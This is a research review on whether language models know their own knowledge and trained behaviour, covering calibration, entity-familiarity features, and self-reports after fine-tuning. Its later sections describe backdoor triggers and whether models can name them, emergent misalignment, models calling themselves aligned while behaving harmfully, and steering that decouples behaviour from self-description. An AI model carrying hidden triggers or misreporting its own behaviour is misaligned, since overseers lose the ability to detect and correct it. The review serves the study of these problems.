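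The predictions carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.928, so it was very good at picking out the problems it could solve, but its probabilities did not match how often it succeeded. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.194, where lower is better. Training on several tasks, including arithmetic, reduced the Brier score to 0.042 but raised the AUC only to 0.987. When the task was predicting the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave itself a low probability of success on almost every passage and had an AUC of 0.606.

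P(IK) also rose when the context contained relevant information. The model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A model could do well on all these tests by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average estimate of the probability that it knew the answer was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. The estimates contained some information specific to each model, but not much. Similarly, in the first round of study for Koriat's students,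 a stranger's judgments predicted their recall almost as well as their own did.

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models before the training that turns them into chatbots. That training seemed to ruin the calibration of the token probabilities, but the researchers largely restored it with a single adjustment that made all the probabilities less extreme. This kind of adjustment is often an easy fix for poor calibration, but poor resolution is harder to fix because the adjustment leaves the answers in much the same order of confidence.

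### Too sure on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% of the answers right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 59%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

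People show the same pattern, and it can occur without a general tendency toward overconfidence. If confidence only loosely tracks difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. To measure how closely the two match, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from official life tables. For the one-year range, models stated 34% on average when the real chance was about 10%.

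The researchers then calculated how fast overconfidence grew as the task became harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, had a slope of 0.996. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. The reasoning models' confidence averaged 53.5%, very close to the real chance of 54.2%. However, this task suits them because a model can work out roughly how lifespans vary, but not whether it remembers a name correctly.

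These models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, some of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident, especially about spatial problems and the wording of books. Nearly all its confidence ratings were close to 25% or above 80%.

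On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right considerably more often. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, and the models' guesses reflected this but their stated confidence did not.

The benchmark ranks models by Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and self-assessment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) score among the models, at 0.103. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. A human volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, compared with about 0.208 for stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's ratings therefore improved on this baseline more than Gemini's did. However, the volunteer could search the internet, and one person is a small sample.

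The newest models seem close to calibrated on ordinary trivia. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, the confidence that models stated with their answers had an expected calibration error of about 3 points for DeepSeek and 5 for Sonnet 5. This result depended on checking the answer key by hand. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the correct number was eight, as a model had answered. Automatic marking also rejected correct answers because of their wording, and put the models' accuracy 3 to 5 points too low. Such mistakes make confident correct answers look overconfident, so some of the overconfidence in studies without a manual check may not be real.

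Small models are much worse at stating confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

### Does reasoning help?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that in 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models that answer directly. They were also better calibrated on knowledge questions where both kinds of model were about equally accurate, so the improvement didn't come from knowing more. The paper attributes it to habits such as considering other answers and checking the first one, which let a model revise its confidence as it reasons.

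More reasoning doesn't always help. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low level to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that models became steadily more overconfident the longer they reasoned. The models had to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-assessment. Reasoning models judged 48.7% of the statements correctly, and letting the system search for evidence raised this to 89.3%.

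*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that asking a model to criticise its own reasoning generally improved calibration but made Claude more overconfident. Liu and colleagues describe experiments on manipulating digits in which long reasoning raised accuracy but reduced resolution, meaning that models were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Reasoning probably helps most when a model can test an answer, for instance by redoing a calculation with a different method or by finding another answer that fits the question better. Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from the weights. If the model keeps reasoning without that fact, it may only produce more arguments for its first guess.

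### Asking about effort instead

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) draws on the idea from psychology that people appraise a task in several ways at once. Twelve models did 38 tasks, from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with three more emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was.

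Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 AUC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage, but effort and ability did best too consistently for that to explain all of it. The emotional ratings were of little use.

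Effort also had the lowest calibration error. This result is harder to interpret, because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not an estimate of the chance of success. The researchers had to convert the ratings into stand-ins for probabilities, and the measured calibration depends on that conversion. The AUC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

The best predictor of a model's failures depended on the kind of task. Effort predicted failure best when a task needed several steps of reasoning. For recalling facts, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, which makes sense because a wrong fact can come as easily as a right one. Ease also misled the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study, who assumed they would remember the answers that came to them quickly. Overall, failures on recall tasks were easier to predict than failures of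 reasoning.

The effort ratings may reflect something about the model itself, not just how hard the question looks. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and the ratings still helped predict errors after the researchers controlled for response length and an outside rating of difficulty.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether models could act on such judgments by letting them decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28.2% of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. This rose to 35.2% when it was prompted to consider its confidence first, and to 39.4% when it was prompted to consider the effort required.

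Gemini 3.0 Flash gained almost nothing from being allowed to decline. Its accuracy was 52.4% when it had to answer and never rose above 53.2%, although the ratings it gave before answering did help predict its failures. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the monitoring was better than the control. A model that answers questions it should have declined may therefore have information about its own ignorance that it fails to act on. (Whether models' estimates of their own success improve with experience, and whether training can improve them, are separate questions.)

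### Familiar names and invented answers

A person's feeling of knowing often comes from the familiarity of the question, and models seem to rely on something similar. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked eight models about 100 famous and 100 obscure subjects, chosen by Wikipedia page views, and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, confidence followed the subject's fame more closely than whether the model had known the answer.

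Among the obscure subjects, page views did not predict confidence. Confidence was only weakly correlated with whether the model had known the particular fact. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The models gave these ratings on a coarse five-point scale after reading a document that contained a false answer, so they may be able to do better under other conditions.

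Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source of this familiarity inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

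Some features were active almost only on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented song called "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers artificially strengthened these features to test whether they affected the model's behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

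The researchers had found these features in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so chat training seems to have taught the model to decline to answer by building on a signal it already had. The "unknown" feature also interfered with recall by weakening the connections that later parts of the network normally use to draw facts from a name.

The signal had much less influence on what the model reported when asked directly. Given the question "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, Gemma leaned toward "yes" even for names it didn't know. Strengthening the features shifted this answer in the expected direction, but only slightly.

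Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and how it can fail. The model declines by default because a set of features active in ordinary conversations pushes it toward replying that it lacks the information. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

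The same thing can happen without interference if a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The name had weakly activated the "known" features, enough to block the default refusal. Once the model had started to answer, it produced something plausible. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer. Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of the computation in a model, so this is probably one of several causes of invented answers.

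Recognising a person's name is thus a poor test of whether a model knows a particular fact about them, but the model's stated confidence in a claim can still carry some information about whether it is true. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of twenty people and give its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. The model's confidence averaged 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.884, but this is a rough estimate because only five claims were contradicted.

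## Can a model describe what fine-tuning has taught it?

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its factual knowledge. If a developer trains a model on thousands of decisions that all follow one unstated rule, the model will probably start to follow that rule. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can also describe such a rule, an ability they called behavioral self-awareness.

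### Teaching a habit without naming it

In the simplest of their experiments, each training example is a choice between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller reward for certain. The scenarios vary, but the example answer is always the risky option for some models and always the safe one for others. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which reused this task, notes that the examples never label either option as risky.

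The researchers then question the model in a new conversation that contains none of its choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking". The researchers also ask for a single word ("Which do you prefer: risk or safety?") or a number from 0 to 100. In another question, they tell the model it has been fine-tuned on lotteries and ask it to guess in which direction.

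With this design, the model can't be repeating a description from the fine-tuning examples, because they contain none, and it can't be inferring its habits from choices earlier in the conversation. A general belief about how AI assistants behave can't explain the result either, because opposite training produces opposite answers. This last control matters because *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general.

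Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training on risky choices may have taught the model both to take risks and to describe itself as risk-seeking. This explanation has not been ruled out, and it would mean that the model gives the right answer without any access to its own tendencies.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first or letting the user guess its goal. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which word it wanted the user to say, for example by having it pick the word from a list of ten or give a dictionary definition.

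*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments on open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning with a large adapter, the models described the trained behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 82% of answers about code. In the word game, the rates were 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". These rates don't seem to come from leading questions alone, because models pushed toward risk and asked about their code, or the other way round, gave the target answer only 10 to 22% of the time.

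### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. To describe the backdoor fully, the model would have to report both that its behaviour depends on a trigger and what the trigger is.

Wang and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemma 3 12B could report a backdoor it had learned. They trained it to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples, but when they asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than it had before training. Betley and colleagues had got better results on this task, so models don't always fail at it.

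Naming the trigger is harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) attributes this to the "reversal curse". A model that has learned to produce B from A often can't produce A from B. Backdoor training teaches the model to respond to the trigger with the bad behaviour, but to name the trigger, it has to work backwards from the behaviour. One remedy is to add reversed training examples, which show the model a bad response and train it to produce the prompt that led to it.

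According to Shen and colleagues, this remedy worked when Betley and colleagues tried it on two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Betley's team showed each model a bad response, asked for a prompt that could have led to it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger. But the flipped examples train the model on much the same task, with the trigger in the correct answer. The models may therefore have succeeded only because they had learned those examples.

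Shen and colleagues' test was less like the training than the earlier test was. They explained to the model what a backdoor is, gave it a request of the kind the trigger affects, and asked it to name the trigger. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 (none) to 1 (an exact match), and kept the best score from up to 200 guesses. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 0, and flipped examples raised their scores to only 0.02 and 0.042. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models reason too poorly for the task and that their backdoors were more complex than the earlier ones. The change of test may also explain part of the difference in results.

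### Into misalignment and back

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. A model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples don't show this wider behaviour, so asking the model to describe it is a harder test of self-report.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They made the models misaligned by training some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

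At each stage, they gave the models 320 provocative prompts, and another model rated how harmful the responses were. They counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. The models also rated themselves in four ways: by choosing between two labels, on a numerical scale, on a scale of agreement, and by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the labels. The averages below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

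| Stage | Trivia: harmfulness | Trivia: self-rating | Code: harmfulness | Code: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all fifteen models, the self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with harmfulness. The wrong-trivia result is particularly striking because giving false answers about capital cities is very different from calling oneself harmful.

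The self-ratings were less accurate after the corrective training. The retrained trivia models were slightly more harmful than the misaligned code models (0.43 against 0.39) but rated themselves much less harmful (0.14 against 0.36), so the self-ratings put the two groups in the wrong order. The full-size trivia model's harmfulness fell to 0.18, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.55. The models' self-ratings may have reflected their typical responses better than the worst of ten, but safety tests are usually meant to find the worst responses.

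Fine-tuned models can also rate themselves as aligned while behaving harmfully. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful example. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system 96 to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when given each prompt ten times, the security-advice model gave at least one harmful response to 97% of prompts, and the legal-advice model did so for 92%.

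These three models did rate themselves as somewhat misaligned on the scales that Vaugrante and colleagues used, scoring 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. So the same model could look partly self-aware on one measure and completely unaware on another. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split between the two groups of training data, though less sharply.

Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to pick out their own responses from pairs in which one response was harmful and the other harmless. The financial-advice model picked 99% of its harmful responses but did no better than chance on its harmless ones. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless responses and 14% of its harmful ones. A model could produce this pattern by always choosing the response that matched its self-image, without recognising anything it had written.

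### A rule the model follows but does not list

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The model first wrote recipes for 900 dishes. A program replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and Agarwal fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. The prompts never mentioned a ban.

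Agarwal then asked the model which ingredients it would use in 100 new dishes. The share of answers that left out all five banned ingredients rose from 4% before training to about 90% after. Agarwal separately asked it to list the ingredients it would use, then any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On average, it named 0.16 of the five banned ingredients as ones it avoided, down from 0.48 before training. Another version, trained with a reward for leaving the ingredients out, complied 92% of the time and named only 0.07 of them.

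The original model's score of 0.48 can't measure knowledge of a constraint, because the model had no such rule before training. It used at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of dishes. Comparing its score with the trained model's therefore doesn't show that training made the model less aware of its own rule.

The results fit better with a general tendency to avoid writing the five words. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the original model included at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes. This fell to 36% after fine-tuning on the edited recipes and to 14% after training with the reward. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have difficulty writing that it avoids garlic. Training a model to take risks doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't teach the model to avoid the word "risky".

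Telling the model about its training helped little. Agarwal told it that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which common ones it would not use. It named at least one of the five avoided ingredients in 19% of answers, compared with 65% for the original model. Adding 20 examples of a correct self-description to the training data raised the 19% to 43%, but the score on the listing question stayed at 0.16.

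Agarwal concludes that the model still had access to its constraints and failed only when it had to list them. He reports that the model's answers about which ingredients it would use correctly predicted whether an ingredient would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guessing from how often each ingredient appeared overall. However, the recipes in this comparison left out garlic only 19% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a model that usually leaves out all five ingredients. Even if the 87.8% figure is right, naming the ingredients for a dish is closer to carrying out the trained behaviour than to describing the rule behind it.

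### Why some reports succeed

| What training taught | Model size (parameters) | What researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 9 billion | A word or number about risk | 100% correct |
| Insecure code | 32 billion | A word or number about security | 82% correct |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 27 billion | The word, a definition or other clues | 72% correct |
| A hidden trigger | 7 and 8 billion | The trigger | No overlap with the real one |
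| Avoiding five ingredients | 8 billion | A list of what it avoids | 0.16 of 5 named |

The successful reports mostly concern traits that people often describe in a word or two. Before fine-tuning, a model will have read about many cautious and reckless people, so it has learned how they act and describe themselves. No similarly familiar concept connects garlic, butter, cream, soy sauce and sugar. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works by pushing the model toward a concept it already has. In a model that learned to play safe, the ten words that training had promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

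The form of the question also matters. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" identifies the behaviour to consider and supplies the possible answers, while an open question does neither. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) asked Qwen3-14B models 100 general questions about their own behaviour, five times each. One model had learned to answer trivia questions falsely and now gave false answers more widely. Another had learned to put poison in fish recipes and had begun to give other dangerous advice. A third had learned to name former German cities and now brought up Nazi-era history unprompted. Without a separately trained reporting adapter, none of the three gave any correct reports.

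Vaugrante and colleagues' models had also learned false trivia, and they did rate themselves as harmful when asked directly. The form of the question may not explain the whole difference in results, because the two studies used different models and some of the behaviours Kutsyk and Zieliński studied appeared only in certain contexts. Someone checking a model also needs some idea of what might have gone wrong before they can ask such a pointed question.

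Size seems less important for simple traits, since a 9-billion-parameter model reported its attitude to risk correctly every time. It may matter more for triggers. Flipped examples were enough for two large models to name their triggers, but Shen and colleagues' small models could do so only after further training that rewarded guesses that worked. When Vaugrante and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training, the two smaller models generally gave themselves lower harmfulness ratings than the full-size one did. But larger models can still be inaccurate. After training on insecure code, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually identified with the aligned system.

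### Does one change affect both behaviour and self-description?

A more precise version of Plunkett and colleagues' alternative explanation is that fine-tuning may shift a model's internal activity toward a general concept such as risk, and that this shift may influence whatever the model does, including how it describes itself. If so, a very simple change to the network should be enough to produce both the behaviour and the report.

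Bozoukov and colleagues found that it is. They used the smallest possible version of a common type of adapter, which adds a term to the usual output of part of the network:

output = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

Here *x* is the input, *W* is the original weights, *A* and *B* are the trained weights, α is a scaling constant and *r* is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, *A* has one row and *B* has one column, so *Ax* is a single number and the adapter can only add a multiple of the vector *B*, whatever the input.

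With a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, the model described itself correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. The rates for the two secret words were 66% and 56%, somewhat lower than with the large adapter. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. A vector trained directly on the example behaviour gave rates of 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%, in the same order.

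Larger adapters can work similarly. Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter in one layer and compared the vectors it added to the network's activity on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors almost always lay along the same line. Such an adapter shifts the model toward risk both when it chooses between lotteries and when it answers questions about itself, so the model can describe its choices correctly without observing them. This would also help explain why triggers are hard to report, since the risky tendency is inactive when the question doesn't contain the trigger.

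*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering results as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The experiment can't show which conclusion is right, because a vector that pushes the model toward risk should make it more likely to answer "risk" whether or not the model detects the push.

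However, training seems to produce a separate shift for each behaviour rather than a common "self-awareness" direction. Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same model on risky choices and on insecure code and found that the two sets of vectors were close to unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. When they removed everything from the risk vectors that overlapped with the code vectors, the model still described its attitude to risk correctly at least 92% of the time.

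A model can also have separate directions for behaving in a certain way and for describing itself as behaving that way. Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful responses was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-rated misalignment in all six models, including the three whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the separation between self-description and behaviour by steering four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-description with two questionnaires written for people, and behaviour with two gambling games. In one game, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon. They counted a steering effect only if it clearly exceeded the effects of random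 vectors.

Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking personalities changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed behaviour. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests, with a median effect 42 times the random variation. Their median effect on self-description was only 1.8 times the random variation, too small to count. By combining a vector of each kind, the researchers could make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

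This is evidence against the idea that one shift always affects both. It also suggests that these models weren't monitoring their behaviour, since a large change in behaviour barely affected what they reported. But the questionnaires covered personality and everyday risks, and someone who turns over more cards in a game isn't necessarily more willing to make a risky investment. Asking the models how many cards they would turn over would have been a fairer test.

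The difference between the games and the original training examples may also explain why Wang and colleagues' vectors affected self-description and the vectors built from the games did not. Wang and colleagues trained on many different scenarios that had risk in common. A vector built from one game can capture something specific to that game, and the choice-based vectors kept only 7% of their effect when tested on the other game. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning strengthens a link between behaviour and self-description that is weak in the original model.

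Plunkett and colleagues' own experiment is the hardest to explain by a general shift. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, each making a different type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Five random weights determined how much each character valued features such as ceiling height, and the training examples showed only the resulting choices. The researchers used the models' new choices to work out which weights they had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each feature.

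The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' answers correlated at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. The reports accounted for only roughly a quarter of the variation in the weights, but a single shift toward a trait like risk-taking couldn't have given the models any information about 500 unrelated numbers.

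A more detailed version of the alternative explanation could still explain the results. Training may have given the models separate associations for each character, which influenced both the choices and the reported weights. The models also answered as Macbeth or another character, so they may have been reporting what they had learned about that character's tastes, as a reader might after seeing 50 of the character's decisions. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected.

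## Does a correct self-report show self-knowledge or a general theory of AI systems?

Suppose a model predicts that it will do better on a science trivia quiz than on the logic section of a law school admission test. Based on Michael and colleagues' results, it will probably be right. But anyone who had read those results could have made the same prediction about almost any model of that generation, so the correct answer may not show that the model knows anything about itself in particular.

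Whether a self-report comes from self-knowledge or a general theory makes little practical difference for a typical model, since a good theory of AI systems will describe it well. It matters when a model is unusual. If an error in the training data has left one model with a bad habit that others lack, a self-report based on how AI systems generally behave will miss the habit and falsely reassure a developer who relies on it.

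### Putting the same question to an outsider

Researchers can test whether a correct answer needed inside information by checking whether someone without that information does just as well. In the simplest version, they ask a model how often it would give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, and then how often a capable AI assistant would. If both answers predict the model's behaviour equally well, asking about the model itself has not improved the prediction.

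Researchers can also ask several models about themselves and compare each model's answers with the behaviour of every model. If a model's answers draw on self-knowledge, they should match its own behaviour better than they match the other models' behaviour.

A model that has seen its past test results may predict the next ones well, but another model shown the same results might too, so a test of self-knowledge needs that second model as a control. Koriat's experiment with pairs of students lacked this kind of control.

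Some experiments ask a model to report on its internal activity rather than its behaviour. The outsider used for comparison can then be a small classifier given only the words in the input. If the classifier can predict the correct report from those words, the model could have done so too, without access to its own activity.

A model may have self-knowledge even if an outsider can answer the same questions about it correctly. A woman may know from her own sensations that she is hungry at noon, but her correct answer isn't evidence of private information, because anyone could have guessed it. An outsider's failure also doesn't prove that the model has self-knowledge, because a better-informed outsider might have succeeded.

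### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) made the first strong case that a model can predict its own behavior better than a well-informed outsider can. The researchers asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its response if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". Models also had to predict whether they would give an even number, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then gave the model the original prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

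The model had to predict a property of its answer because it could have reproduced the answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt. It also had to make this prediction without writing out any reasoning.

Before special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. They drew the questions from six sets of tasks and tested each model on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

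That improvement is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who studied the examples would learn what GPT-4o tends to say. So the researchers trained other models on the same number and mix of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, then had them predict that behaviour too.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Predictions by GPT-4o | Predictions by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct |
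| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.8% correct | 48.5% correct |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model could. This can't be because one model was better at the task, since the advantage appeared in both directions. Giving the other model more training examples wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did.

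Llama also became better at predicting how likely its different answers were, although its training examples showed only its most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second character would be "a" with a probability of 70% and "e" with 30%. On a task of this kind that was not in the training, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after self-prediction training. The outsider's average gap was 21.3 points. Llama improved less on other properties of the answer.

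Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour that the model had to predict. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model already trained in self-prediction on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the new training examples asked for predictions, but the training also changed the model's answers to other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. On a yes-or-no question about whether its choice fitted a given ethical stance, its predictions matched the new answer 76% of the time and the old one 24%.

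The researchers suggest a mechanism that does not require the model to have detected the effects of its training. In self-simulation, the model internally works out the answer it would give and then reads off the second character. Training that changes the answer also changes the prediction, even if the model has no information that any training took place. Similarly, a woman can say which animal she would name by thinking of one, without knowing that she would have named a different one last year.

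Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, and that name depends on many words that come before it. The training also did not consistently help with tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Binder and colleagues count any correct report that a stronger model could not make from the same training data. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* starts from a richer notion, whose standard cases involve deliberately attending to one's own conscious experiences. The experiments provide no evidence about whether models have such experiences.

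*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a stricter standard that Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. If GPT-4o is asked to predict the second character of its response to a prompt, an outsider with access to the model could give it that prompt and read the character. This would take about as much computation as asking for the prediction and would almost always give the right answer. Nobody can do this to a person, which is one reason people's reports about themselves are so useful to others.

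### Predicting one's own habits

Developers are more likely to need to know how often a model will lie under pressure or break a rule than what the second character of its answer will be. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of such behavior with nine evaluations, which also covered demographic bias, ordinary test performance and cheating on tasks. They used twelve model configurations from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

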